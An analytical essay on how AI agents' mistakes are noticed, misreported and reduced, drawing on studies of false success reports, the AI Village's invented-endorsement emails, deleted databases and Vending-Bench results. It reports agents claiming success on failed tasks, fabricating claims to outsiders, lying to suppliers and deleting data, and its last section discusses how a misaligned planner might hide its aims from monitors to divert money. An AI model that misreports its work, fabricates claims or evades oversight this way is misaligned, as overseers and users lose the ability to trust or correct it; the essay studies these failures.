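### From mistake to public report

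Before the public can learn from a mistake, somebody has to notice its effect, trace the effect to the agent, work out why the agent did it and report it. The chance that a mistake gets through all four steps is

P = P(noticed) × P(traced | noticed) × P(understood | traced) × P(reported | understood)

Each term after the first is the chance of passing that step for a mistake that has passed the earlier ones.

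Suppose, purely for illustration, that each step from noticing a mistake to reporting it has an 80 per cent chance of success. Out of 100 mistakes, people notice 80, trace 64 to the agent, understand 51 and report 41, so the public never hears a full account of the other 59. If each chance is 90 per cent, the public still misses a full account of 34. If people notice only 20 per cent of the mistakes and the other chances stay at 90 per cent, the public hears a full account of about 15 in 100.

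Publicly known cases can overstate the share of mistakes that are obvious. Suppose agents make 100 obvious mistakes and 100 hidden ones, and people notice 95 of the obvious ones and 20 of the hidden ones. If noticed mistakes of both kinds are equally likely to become public, about 83 per cent of the publicly known mistakes will be obvious, although obvious mistakes are only half of the total.

People may need to hear about only one mistake of each kind, but even a mistake that agents make repeatedly can stay hidden. If agents make the same mistake ten times, and each has an independent 15 per cent chance of becoming public, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.85^10, or about 80 per cent. Often the chances won't be independent, because whatever hid a mistake the first time, such as a missing log or a customer who never checks the bill, will probably hide it again.

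### Eggs, databases and quiet failures

In November 2026, an agent ordered 72 eggs for the investor Matt Smith. In the chat that Smith posted on X, which Landymore quotes, the agent mentions that Smith had checked out the shopping cart himself. He had evidently overlooked the four cartons on the screen, but the mistake was easy to notice once the eggs were at his door. It was also easy to trace, since the agent had filled the cart. Nobody ever found out why the agent had chosen four cartons, and the agent said it couldn't find any note explaining the choice.

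Smith said it was the first time that something an AI made up had affected him in the real world, though he may not have noticed earlier cases.

People also notice quickly when a database is empty. After an agent deleted PocketOS's data, customers were soon at rental counters asking for cars that nobody had a record of. If the agent had only changed one return date from Tuesday to Thursday, nobody would have noticed until the car didn't come back on the expected day, and the clerk would probably have blamed a typing error.

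*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes eight weeks of quiet failures in a personal assistant system that Wu owns and runs. The system has about 40 scheduled jobs and sends Wu the results as chat messages. Wu investigated 22 incidents in which something had failed while the automatic monitoring reported no problem. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. About 70 per cent came to light because a person read the output and thought it looked wrong. The system's 4,286 software tests found almost none, partly because Wu didn't count failures that a test caught immediately.

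The 13-hour failure happened because the agent didn't know that the system reserved the filename HEARTBEAT.md for a special purpose. After finishing a task, the agent wrote a note about it in a file with that name. Any text in that file caused the model to answer messages with a code meaning that nothing needed attention. Another part of the system removed the code before sending the reply, so the user got no replies.

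In another incident, a bug gave a model error messages instead of the notes it was supposed to summarise. The model turned the errors into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened, and the system sent it out as a routine update. Because the update looked like real news, the fault was harder to spot than if the update had been blank.

The 60-day failure shows how hard the third step can be. A backup to an external disk kept failing, and Wu ruled out six explanations before discovering that the operating system was denying access to the disk. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, and their empty results suggested that nothing was wrong.

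Many of these were ordinary software faults rather than mistakes by a model, and all came from one system. Wu classified them without independent reviewers. The list does not include any failure that was still hidden when the study ended.

### Reports of success

When an agent reports success, people lose their main reason to look for a mistake. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) measured how often agents that fail a task report success, using two sets of simulated tasks. In tau2-bench, agents serve customers of an airline, a shop and a telephone company. In AppWorld, they run errands in apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Software checks whether each task was completed, so finding a failure doesn't depend on anyone suspecting one.

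| Tasks | Failed runs | Share the agent reported as a success |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% |
| tau2-bench, shop | 895 | 47% |
| tau2-bench, telephone company | 442 | 3% |
| AppWorld, two agent designs | 1,879 | 75.8% |

The AppWorld figure covers only the two of four agent designs that sometimes reported failure. Advani excluded the other two because they reported success every time they finished, whatever had happened, and also excluded runs that ended without any report. The models were old ones, such as GPT-4o.

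The share ranged from 13 per cent of failures for GPT-5.2 on tau2-bench to 89 per cent for DeepSeekCoder on AppWorld. These figures come from different tasks, so they don't compare the models fairly. On tau2-bench alone, the highest share was 79 per cent, for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length before it acts. Its reasoning tended to contain arguments that an action should have worked instead of checks on whether it had.

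These are percentages of failed runs, but a user doesn't know which runs failed and wants to know how likely a report of success is to be false. On tau2-bench the agents completed most tasks, and the 616 false successes made up about 6 per cent of the 9,876 runs. On AppWorld the two designs reported success 2,014 times, and 1,425 of those reports (71 per cent) were false. People would soon learn to distrust the AppWorld agents, but the tau2-bench agents are right often enough that a busy person might stop checking them.

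False success was rare in the telephone company's tasks, where the simulated customer could check the phone independently. Advani suggests that this may explain the low figure, but treats the idea as a hypothesis because tau2-bench has only one set of tasks like this and it produced just 15 false successes.

Some newer models make the opposite error. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), agents doing the telephone company's tasks had to label their progress in every message. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash labelled finished tasks correctly only 48 to 64 per cent of the time, and all their wrong labels understated their progress. But this caution may depend on the situation. In scripted tests of nine models, false claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent when the researchers took away a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step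 to another system. Some of those agents may have meant only that their own part was done, but their claims would still have misled a customer waiting for the result.

### Why reviewers miss false successes

Many companies use a second model to read an agent's record and judge whether the task was done. Advani tested five models in this role with several kinds of instructions. Each judge's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen false success as more doubtful than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge 1. On tau2-bench, no judge scored above 0.65, even with the full task specification.

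The judges seem to have treated a confident closing message as evidence that the agent had done the work. They were better at spotting failures that the agent had openly admitted, which companies need the least help finding. Confident wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because removing the closing message raised the best score only from 0.58 to 0.64. The best score was 0.54 on AppWorld, where agents write no closing message. Advani found that the judges also took a long series of actions as a sign of success, even when the agent had only read data.

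A simple statistical program, trained on labelled examples from tau2-bench, did much better. When Advani had it flag the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs, it caught 72 per cent of the false successes, while the best judge caught 13 per cent. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it did much worse when it was trained on the airline's tasks and tested on the shop's, or the reverse. Current models might be better judges than the ones in the study, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The judges had only the record to work from, and a judge that could check the database would have a far easier job.

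*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74 per cent of which depended mainly on human evaluation. But people can also miss errors that automatic checks don't catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. The instructions explained that the automatic checks covered only the basics, and in 71 tasks the agent's code contained an error that these checks didn't catch. Participants fixed the error in 28 of those tasks. In 34 of the 43 where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

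Participants readily noticed when the checks failed visibly, and this may have made them more careful for a short time. They caught 12 of 24 quiet errors in tasks directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty. If the effect is real, it is a problem for the optimist claim, because a visible failure is a less useful warning if people relax after the next success.

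### The emails from the AI Village

False statements to outsiders are even harder to catch, because the reader usually can't see the agent's records. In late 2025, AI Village staff discovered that four Claude agents had tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Tekofsky reports that most contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or people adopting the agents' game.

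One of these claims was about a web tool the agents had built to help people find out which benefits they can apply for. They offered it to charities, but only Heifer International answered, and it politely declined twice, in separate replies to Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. AI Village quotes Sonnet 4.5's reasoning that the refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool". Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had validated the tool. In later emails, the agents wrote that Heifer found it valuable, then that a senior director had tested it, and finally that Heifer was "deploying globally".

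Claude Opus 4.1 had both the refusal and the supposed validation in its notes, but it repeated the false version. The agents promoted their puzzle game in the same way, with made-up testimonials from teachers and a claim that major healthcare organisations were using it.

Someone at another charity who read in an email that Heifer had adopted the tool would have had little reason to doubt it. Heifer knew the truth but was unlikely to see that email. The staff could compare the emails with Heifer's replies because they had access to both.

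The agents had also invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen messages reached anybody. This limited the damage and meant fewer people could complain.

The staff told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. The discovery also led the staff to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, where they found 64 cases of stated intent to fabricate, or about one per 1,700 summaries. These included fake web addresses and reports of actions the agent had never taken. This rate does not measure how often the agents said false things, since the staff had found no stated intent to deceive behind the emails. When Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented figures for the game's popularity, its reasoning mentioned only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". A search for stated intent would therefore have missed most of the emails, and it would work even less well on an agent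 that deliberately concealed its plans.

### Who corrects errors in daily use

Users of coding agents can catch mistakes more easily because they can run the code. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects. They used a model to find episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done, and kept the 16,118 that the conversation clearly supported. They call these episodes "misalignment", by which they mean any mismatch with what the developer asked for or wanted, including plain coding errors.

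In 1,504 episodes, or only 9.33 per cent, the conversation showed how the problem ended. In 91.49 per cent of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52 per cent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 per cent.

The study covers only mistakes that a developer objected to. Once a developer has complained, the complaint is usually what gets the problem fixed. This doesn't show that agents almost never correct themselves, because the data leave out mistakes that an agent fixed before the developer saw them. They also leave out mistakes that the developer missed or quietly repaired by hand.

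Agents corrected themselves more often when the computer reported the error. They did so in about a fifth of the resolved episodes involving faulty commands, which often produce an error message immediately.

The agent misreported its own work in 22.58 per cent of all episodes, for example by saying that a test had passed when it had not. Even with the whole conversation available, Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in nearly half of these cases, compared with about a quarter of episodes overall.

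The developers caught most of these problems before they did lasting damage. About 90 per cent led only to wasted effort and lost trust, and just 11 episodes caused hard-to-reverse harm to a system. The developers had chosen to make their sessions public, and people who do that may watch their agents more closely than most.

### What a public catalogue can measure

Several groups collect reports of agent failures, and one of the largest collections is *The Agent Incident Registry* by Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026). They gathered 602 candidate reports from sources such as incident databases, security advisories, court records and the press. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In 184 of them, somebody was harmed. Most of the others describe weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anybody was hurt.

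A catalogue like this is good evidence that a kind of failure happens, and it can also show what safety tests leave out. The registry contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, including destructive commands and posts that nobody had asked the agent to publish. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a widely known set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involves an attacker. An agent could therefore pass them all and still delete a database by mistake.

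The registry can't show how often agents fail, because nobody has counted how many times agents did the work. Of the 92 recorded failures without an attacker, 87 (95 per cent) caused real harm. The share is probably lower among all agent failures, since few people write up a mistake that harmed nobody.

Proportions within the registry also depend on who reports. Of the records in which a generative AI agent had acted, 24 per cent involved real harm. That share rises to 31 per cent without the records from one security researcher's website, and to 40 per cent without the ten largest sources. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources contain no information on how any safeguards performed. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

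Attackers play a much larger role in another catalogue. This registry has 81 records in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm, and 34 of them (42 per cent) involved no attacker. In the collection of 253 incidents behind ROGUE-AI, the figure was 62 out of 72 (86 per cent). The two teams searched different sources and used different rules about what to count, so neither figure is a safe estimate for agents in general. The higher figure is weak evidence that most harm comes from agents' ordinary mistakes.

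Individual reports have gaps too. Some failures in ROGUE-AI recurred only after the researchers restored product details missing from the reports, and much of what the public heard about Replit's deleted database came from an agent that had wrongly said the data could not be recovered. Wu argues that incident reports should also state how long a failure stayed hidden and who noticed it. A catalogue that included these facts could at least show which kinds of mistake tend to stay hidden longest.

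### Are closely watched experiments a fairer sample?

Much of the evidence about agents' blunders comes from closely watched experiments rather than the press. Anthropic and Andon Labs could read their AI shopkeepers' messages, and the AI Village keeps logs of everything its agents do. Observers with the full record can find mistakes that were harmless or too dull for a news story, so this evidence should be less biased towards spectacular failures than press reports.

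*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a full record can reveal about mistakes. One scientist and a team of Claude agents studied tiny crystals with a powerful X-ray source. A lead agent divided the work among specialist agents that controlled the instrument, analysed the images and chose where to measure next. The researchers kept every message from three sessions totalling more than 50 hours, and identified who had introduced, caught and fixed each corrected error.

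The scientist caught 12 per cent of the specialist agents' corrected errors in each of the first two sessions and 26 per cent in the third. The agents caught the rest. A record based only on the scientist's memory would have left out most of these errors. Between 32 and 41 per cent of all corrections dealt with a mistaken statement, such as a misread result, and needed no change to the work.

The scientist's catches were still important. In one case, the agents were supposed to be able to take measurements as little as 0.01 millimetres apart. The lead agent checked the setting for this and confirmed that it was correct, but the program was not applying it. The scientist caught the problem by looking at a map of the results, which showed that the measurements were still on a 0.05-millimetre grid.

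Mistakes can go unnoticed even in a full record. Luthra and colleagues counted errors by finding corrections, so their figures omit any error that neither the scientist nor an agent caught. They also used a model to sort the messages, although human reviewers and other models broadly supported the main results. When someone publishes only part of a complete record, as Andon Labs does in accounts of its own businesses, the fairness of the account depends on what they select.

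Tests like Advani's come closest to a complete count of mistakes, because software checks the result of every run against the right answer. But somebody has to know that answer beforehand, which is seldom possible for an agent running a real shop for months.

Experiments monitored by researchers give a fairer sample of the mistakes agents make than headlines do. But these experiments are a poor guide to how often people notice mistakes, because ordinary businesses don't have researchers reading the agent's messages.

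## How fast the blunders decline

Most of the best-known blunders came from models that their makers have since replaced several times. Claude Sonnet 3.7 sold metal cubes at a loss while running Anthropic's office shop in spring 2025, and a few months later o3 offered other agents the use of a phone it didn't have. A dangerous AI would presumably be a later model, so if newer models have stopped making such mistakes, the old cases are poor evidence that AIs will lack many of the facts their plans need, which is step 2 of the optimist claim.

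### Errors per decision, per task and in total

People who say that agents make fewer errors may mean errors per decision, errors per task, or total errors across all agents. One of these can fall while another rises.

If an agent gets each decision wrong with probability p, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a task of n decisions is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose running a shop for a week takes 200 decisions. An agent with an error rate of 1 per cent has an 87 per cent chance of making at least one error that week (1 − 0.99^200). If the rate falls to 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 18 per cent, so most weeks pass without an error.

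Longer tasks can cancel this gain. People give more work to an agent they trust, and if the improved agent makes 2,000 decisions per task instead of 200, its chance of making at least one error returns to 86 per cent.

Even when agents make errors less often, the total number of errors may not fall, because companies may give them more tasks. Suppose an old agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, a new one gets 0.1% wrong, and each task takes 200 decisions. If companies gave the old agent 1,000 tasks a month and give the new one 10,000, each agent makes about 2,000 errors a month. The old agent's errors are spread over about 870 tasks and the new one's over about 1,800, so about twice as many customers encounter an error.

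Real errors are not independent. An agent that wrongly believes a mailing list exists can make dozens of bad decisions as a result. When errors cluster like this, fewer tasks contain any error than the formula predicts, but the affected tasks go worse. The formula also gives a mispriced can of Coke the same weight as a deleted database.

The published accounts of the shops include profits and examples of mistakes but not the number of decisions the agents made, so readers can only guess how often a decision was a mistake.

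### What changed in Project Vend's second phase

By December 2025, Anthropic had changed nearly everything about its office shop except the products. The table lists the main changes and how Anthropic judged each.

| Change | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, then 4.5, in place of 3.7 | Not assessed separately |
| Compulsory checks of price and delivery time before answering a customer | Among the most effective changes |
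| A web browser and better tools for researching products | Helped a lot |
| Purchase costs always visible | Meant to make sales at a loss less likely, not assessed separately |
| Records of customers, suppliers and orders | Not assessed separately |
| Links for collecting payment before ordering, and reminders | Not assessed separately |
| Better instructions | Helped to reduce unwise discounts |
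| A chief executive agent, Seymour Cash | Not much help, and perhaps a hindrance |
| A separate agent, Clothius, for custom merchandise | Successful, partly because its role was clearly separate |

Weeks with a loss became rare as the phase went on. The business grew from one fridge to two machines in San Francisco, one in New York and one in London. Clothius even made a profit on some tungsten cubes, and doing so became much easier after Andon Labs bought a machine to engrave them in-house.

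The compulsory checks generally led the AI shopkeeper to set higher prices and promise longer waits. Anthropic compares them to bureaucratic procedures, which give employees a kind of institutional memory. The comparison fits because the checks helped a shopkeeper that did not remember previously promising items at too low a price.

Some of the improvement may have come from the employees losing interest in asking for discounts. Anthropic also adjusted the set-up throughout, with no clean break between the phases, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading.

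The agents kept making small mistakes. In one message, Seymour Cash set a sales target of $15,000, reported sales of $2,649.20 so far, and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, which is about $64 too low. Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, including rescue from situations customers had created.

The most striking blunders of the second phase, such as the onion contract, the job offer to a security officer and the election of a customer as chief executive, began with requests that a snack shop rarely gets. Anthropic could require a price check because it had already watched the agent quote bad prices, but it had no similar reason to require a check for laws about onions.

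### The AI Village in early and late 2025

Tekofsky reports a large improvement in the AI Village between spring and winter 2025. o3 regularly dropped its assigned goals to work on spreadsheets and made up a phone and a budget, while the newer GPT-5.2 showed neither problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed despair and gave up, but Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches in a chess tournament and made 18 exhibits for a digital museum, while the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 played eight matches and made eight exhibits.

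The two Claude models worked towards the same goals over the same days, so theirs is the fairest comparison, but it measures pace more than mistakes. The comparison between the OpenAI models is weaker because GPT-5.2 came out only in December 2025 and had only a few weeks to make mistakes, whereas o3 had months. The organisers had also removed o3 because it kept spreading false information, so the later agents worked in a group chat with one fewer source of false beliefs.

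Agents still made mistakes in late 2025. Claude agents sent charities and journalists the emails with invented endorsements in autumn 2025, and Gemini 3 Pro doubted that the year was real. When its goal was an empty inbox, it archived every email at once. Tekofsky describes the later agents as more truthful and better at staying on task, but says they often became less effective after finishing the most obvious work.

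One episode suggests that agents also became harder to mislead. During 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro's complaints about broken software had led other agents to doubt their own computers. When it imagined an adversary in June 2026, the other agents, many of them newer, helped it disprove the theory. The organisers had asked them to help, which must have made them more sceptical of Gemini's account. Still, Gemini had repeated its old error after another year of experience, so time in the Village alone had not corrected it.

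### A simulated year of vending

Vending-Bench 2 compares many models running the same simulated business. It is Andon Labs' successor to the simulation in which an agent reported a $2 fee to the FBI. Each agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. According to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version is messier than the old one, with some suppliers that try to cheat the agent, late deliveries, trusted suppliers that go out of business and customers who demand refunds. Agents also get better tools for notes and reminders.

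Andon Labs also runs a competitive version, in which several agents sell at the same location and undercut one another. Scores from the two versions are not comparable. GPT-6 Sol, for example, averaged $14,428 alone and $10,530 against two rivals. Except where it gives a ranking or a comparison, the table gives only solo results, averaged over five or six runs, from the leaderboard and from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

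| Model | Released by | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Well below Opus 4.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | Well below Opus 4.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | $9,619 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | $11,182 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | $5,422 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
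| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 12th place |

The best score has risen by about $822 a month. xAI's Grok models improved faster, from $35 for Grok 4.3 to $10,537 for Grok 4.7. The models at the top of the leaderboard now keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas agents in the original simulation often stopped selling after a few weeks or months.

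The best models are still far from the maximum. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of that. If the best score kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. Progress may well be faster, since Astra beat Claude Opus 5 by more than $4,300 within two months of Opus 5's release, which TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, dates to late July. The $63,000 also assumes very good play. The one person who played the original simulation did worse than the best model of the time.

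### New models that did worse

Several newer models scored lower than older ones, which suggests that blunders don't simply vanish as models become more capable. The $1,947 drop from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 might be chance, since it is smaller than the $2,094 margin the leaderboard gives for Opus 5 alone. The drop from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 was much clearer.

Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes mistakes the company normally saw in much weaker models. Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for an overpriced membership. It accepted prices about twice as high and often left its machine mostly empty. It also rewrote the same strategy document about a hundred times per run and kept overlapping notes under names such as "endgame_plan" and "ENDGAME_PLAN".

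The result surprised Andon Labs, so it reran the test with only the reasoning effort changed. The original runs used "Max", which lets the model write the most before acting. At the lower "High" setting, Opus 4.8 did much better, though still worse than Opus 4.7. At "Max", it had written about five times as much reasoning, which filled its context window sooner and made the scaffold summarise its history more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning made the agent forget more.

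This explanation is plausible, since summaries often drop important instructions, but it is incomplete. Opus 4.8 was also bad at resisting hostile agents, a weakness that Anthropic reported in the model's system card, according to a post collected by Backlist. The explanation also did not apply to the next model, Claude Fable 5, which scored well below Opus 4.7 at every reasoning effort, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

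The strangest result is that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th at running a vending machine. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, during testing, the new models took the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and put it into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours of work. Eleven models had scored at least $8,018 on the vending machine task by late September, so Fable 5.2's balance was probably around $8,000, or a little higher if other new models had joined the leaderboard since.

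Fable 5.2 did not lack information about its situation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese account of an Andon Labs post, says that the model knew it was in a test and had read the benchmark's paper. It recalled that the simulation gave each product a reference price, a base level of sales and a sensitivity to price. It suspected that a supplier's closure was a trap and that a customer's complaint was an exam question. It was partly right, because the simulation does include cheating suppliers and sudden closures. But its orders were too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly.

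The model knew a lot about how demand works, which would help a real shopkeeper, but it still earned less than several older models. Its suspicion that it was being tested may have caused the small orders, in which case knowing about the test did harm, but the account doesn't establish this.

The scores are also an imperfect measure of blunders. An agent can increase its balance without making fewer mistakes, by bargaining harder or, as several of these models did, by lying to suppliers.

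### Good at vending, worse at coffee

Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs described the real vending machines much more favourably in June 2026. He told executives at a Fortune conference that the machine at Anthropic had done so well after six months that it became a bit boring. After a year, he said, "I don’t actually think humans can do much better", as Lichtenberg reports.

Petersson's remark seems to conflict with his company's own estimate for the simulation. It estimated that the strong human strategy would have earned nearly six times as much as Opus 4.7, which had the best solo score at the time. Both could be true, because the businesses differ. The office machines had cooperative suppliers, familiar customers and, at least in Anthropic's second phase, a person who checked every purchase. A human would have little room to improve on an agent that restocks snacks for the same few hundred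 people. Petersson was also promoting agents to potential customers.

The same company's café and store were then about seven weeks old, and were ordering too much and losing money. Months later, they had still not made a profit. Petersson acknowledged that agents perform better in simpler businesses, and that a café and a shop are messier because they involve contractors, staff and city officials. He guessed that AI was zero years away from running a vending machine company, two years from something like Walmart and five from health care. He attributed the differences to regulation and physical unpredictability, not to how much intelligence the work requires.

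### How fast agents improve in general

Tests of general ability show much faster progress than the café does. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures each model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. METR reports in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

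An agent that succeeds only half the time is not reliable enough to run a shop or manage a database. If an agent were equally likely to fail in every hour of a task, its chance of completing a task of length t would be 0.5^(t/h), where h is its horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would then be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes, and one with a one-hour horizon only on tasks of up to about 52 seconds. This model is rough, but it shows how an agent can improve a great deal and still be unsafe to leave alone for an afternoon.

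Agents have also improved strikingly at paid work. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2, the same model that struggled with a vending machine, scored 41.3 per cent.

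Part of the contrast may come from how much the agents have to find out for themselves. A freelance project comes with a brief and the necessary files, and a software task with a checkable answer usually includes the information needed to reach it. The manager of a new café isn't told that the café has no stove. Freelance and software tests can therefore show large improvements in skill without showing how well agents handle missing information.

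*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to consistency. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and the researchers built them from questions that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks show a model's best performance but not its worst.

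This matters to a business because an agent makes similar decisions repeatedly, and a model that handles one refund correctly may mishandle a slightly different one. However, most of the wrong answers came from questions about images, and many shop agents work mainly with text.

### Do blunders vanish, or return in new settings?

Optimistically, these trends could mean that blunders come from weak models and will vanish as models improve. They could also mean that blunders become rare where people have had time to find and fix them, but return whenever an agent starts unfamiliar work. Which reading is right matters for step 2 of the optimist claim, because a plan to seize power would put an AI in a situation that no agent had worked in before.

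The first reading has support. Later agents in the Village stopped inventing phones and budgets, and strong models now rarely promise reminders they can't deliver. But if this reading were right, a more capable model should do better almost everywhere, and Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.2 did not. Current models also still repeat many past blunders when Wang and colleagues recreate the incidents, even though the incidents are public.

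The second reading explains more of what happened to the shops. The agents in Anthropic's office became reliable at selling snacks, then one with the same kind of set-up gave away its stock in The Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Andon Labs' agents mastered vending machines, then one ordered eggs for a café without a stove. But the new settings were also harder. The journalists were trying to bankrupt the agent, and a café has staff and fresh food to manage. A fair test would move an experienced agent to an unfamiliar business that was no more difficult.

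The newest evidence has the same weakness. On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs had Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each start five real online businesses based on their own ideas. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card and a website, and that no human could help. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to make sales, and had to deliver within 24 hours.

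All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. Together they made 12 sales and lost $2,742. A service called Same Day Funeral Programs lost the most, $503, and made two sales. GPT-6.2 Astra made no sales but ranked first, with an average loss of $89 per business, mainly because it spent so little.

The results measure losses rather than the number of blunders. Most people would also be losing money three days after starting a business, and there was no human group for comparison. Still, the results show that skill in a simulation, or in one well-known trade, does not immediately produce a profit in a new trade.

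The second reading needs one amendment, because agents now start new work at a higher level. In spring 2025, an agent could not reliably tell customers which account to pay. A year later, agents in new businesses obtained permits, hired staff and arranged electricity before their first customers arrived. They still made mistakes, but an earlier agent would probably not have got far enough to make them.

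### Models or scaffolds?

Very few of these comparisons change only the model or only the scaffold. Anthropic changed both in Project Vend, and it reports no trial of Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the new tools or of Sonnet 4.5 with the old ones. Showing the agent what it paid for a cube would probably have helped Sonnet 3.7 too, so the scaffold change probably explains much of why the agent stopped selling at a loss. The agents remained susceptible to absurd requests after both changes.

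Vending-Bench 2 isolates the model's effect much better, because every agent gets the same tools and instructions. The difference between Grok 4.3's $35 and GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 therefore comes almost entirely from the models. But the rerun of Opus 4.8 shows that the model and scaffold can interact. A setting meant to make the model think harder apparently made it overflow its memory, and the extra thinking might have helped in a scaffold with more room.

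In other controlled tests, the most effective fix depended on the error. Using a stronger model reduced empty promises more than telling weaker models what they could do. In ROGUE-AI, a better model reduced the harm, but requiring the user's confirmation stopped it even with weaker models.

Cheaper models make the total number of blunders harder to forecast. A simulated year of vending costs $104 in fees with GPT-6 Sol and $810 with GPT-6 Astra, and Sol achieves 93 per cent of Astra's score. A company could run nearly eight machines with Sol for the price of one with Astra, but that would mean nearly eight times as many decisions that could go wrong.

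The two kinds of improvement also differ in how well they transfer to new jobs. A more capable model brings its abilities to every job, including its greater readiness to check a doubtful claim. A scaffold that displays the cost of tungsten cubes is useless in a café, where someone first has to discover that the agent needs to know about the stove.

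## Whether assistants' blunders predict a misaligned planner's failures

The agents that bought useless eggs and deleted live databases were mostly trying to do their jobs, whereas a misaligned planner would not be and would have reason to hide its aims. Step 3 of the optimist claim is that such a planner would act despite its gaps in knowledge. Nobody has knowingly watched one try, so the claim depends on how well the mistakes of well-meaning agents predict those of a misaligned one. In 2026 some agents also lied, fixed prices and broke into another company's computers, which is more relevant evidence than the egg purchases.

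### Why the blunders might carry over

If a company ever creates a misaligned planner, it will probably do so by accident, using the methods it uses to make assistants. The planner would have learned from the same kind of text and would work through the same kind of scaffold, with the same limits on its memory and tools. A misaligned planner running the Stockholm café would have had no more information about the kitchen than Mona did, whatever its goals.

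Bad aims don't give an agent the facts it lacks, and they require it to know more. Suppose the café's agent secretly wanted to divert money to rent computers of its own. It would have to know who reads the bank statements, whether the bank questions payments to new recipients, and whether anybody reads the agent's reasoning. It would also need every fact Mona needed, because people look more closely at an agent that runs a café badly. If the plan depended on ten independent guesses, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance that all of them were right would be about 35 per cent (0.9^10).

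Secrecy makes these gaps harder to fill. Many false beliefs ended only when somebody else corrected them, as when an employee pointed out the Onion Futures Act or other agents talked Gemini 2.5 Pro out of its belief in an imaginary adversary. An agent that hides its plan can't ask a colleague to check it. It may also lose the plan when its context fills up, unless it keeps notes that somebody may read.

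But secrecy may hinder a planner less than this suggests, because many useful questions sound innocent, such as a bookkeeper asking who approves large payments. The calculation also holds only if one wrong guess ruins the whole plan, and a good planner would try to learn each fact before relying on it. A planner with the assistants' training would have their strengths too. Mona, for example, obtained permits and hired staff in its first weeks.

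Even if a misaligned planner lacked many facts, it might avoid plans that depend on them, just as a burglar who can't tell whether a house has an alarm can choose another house.

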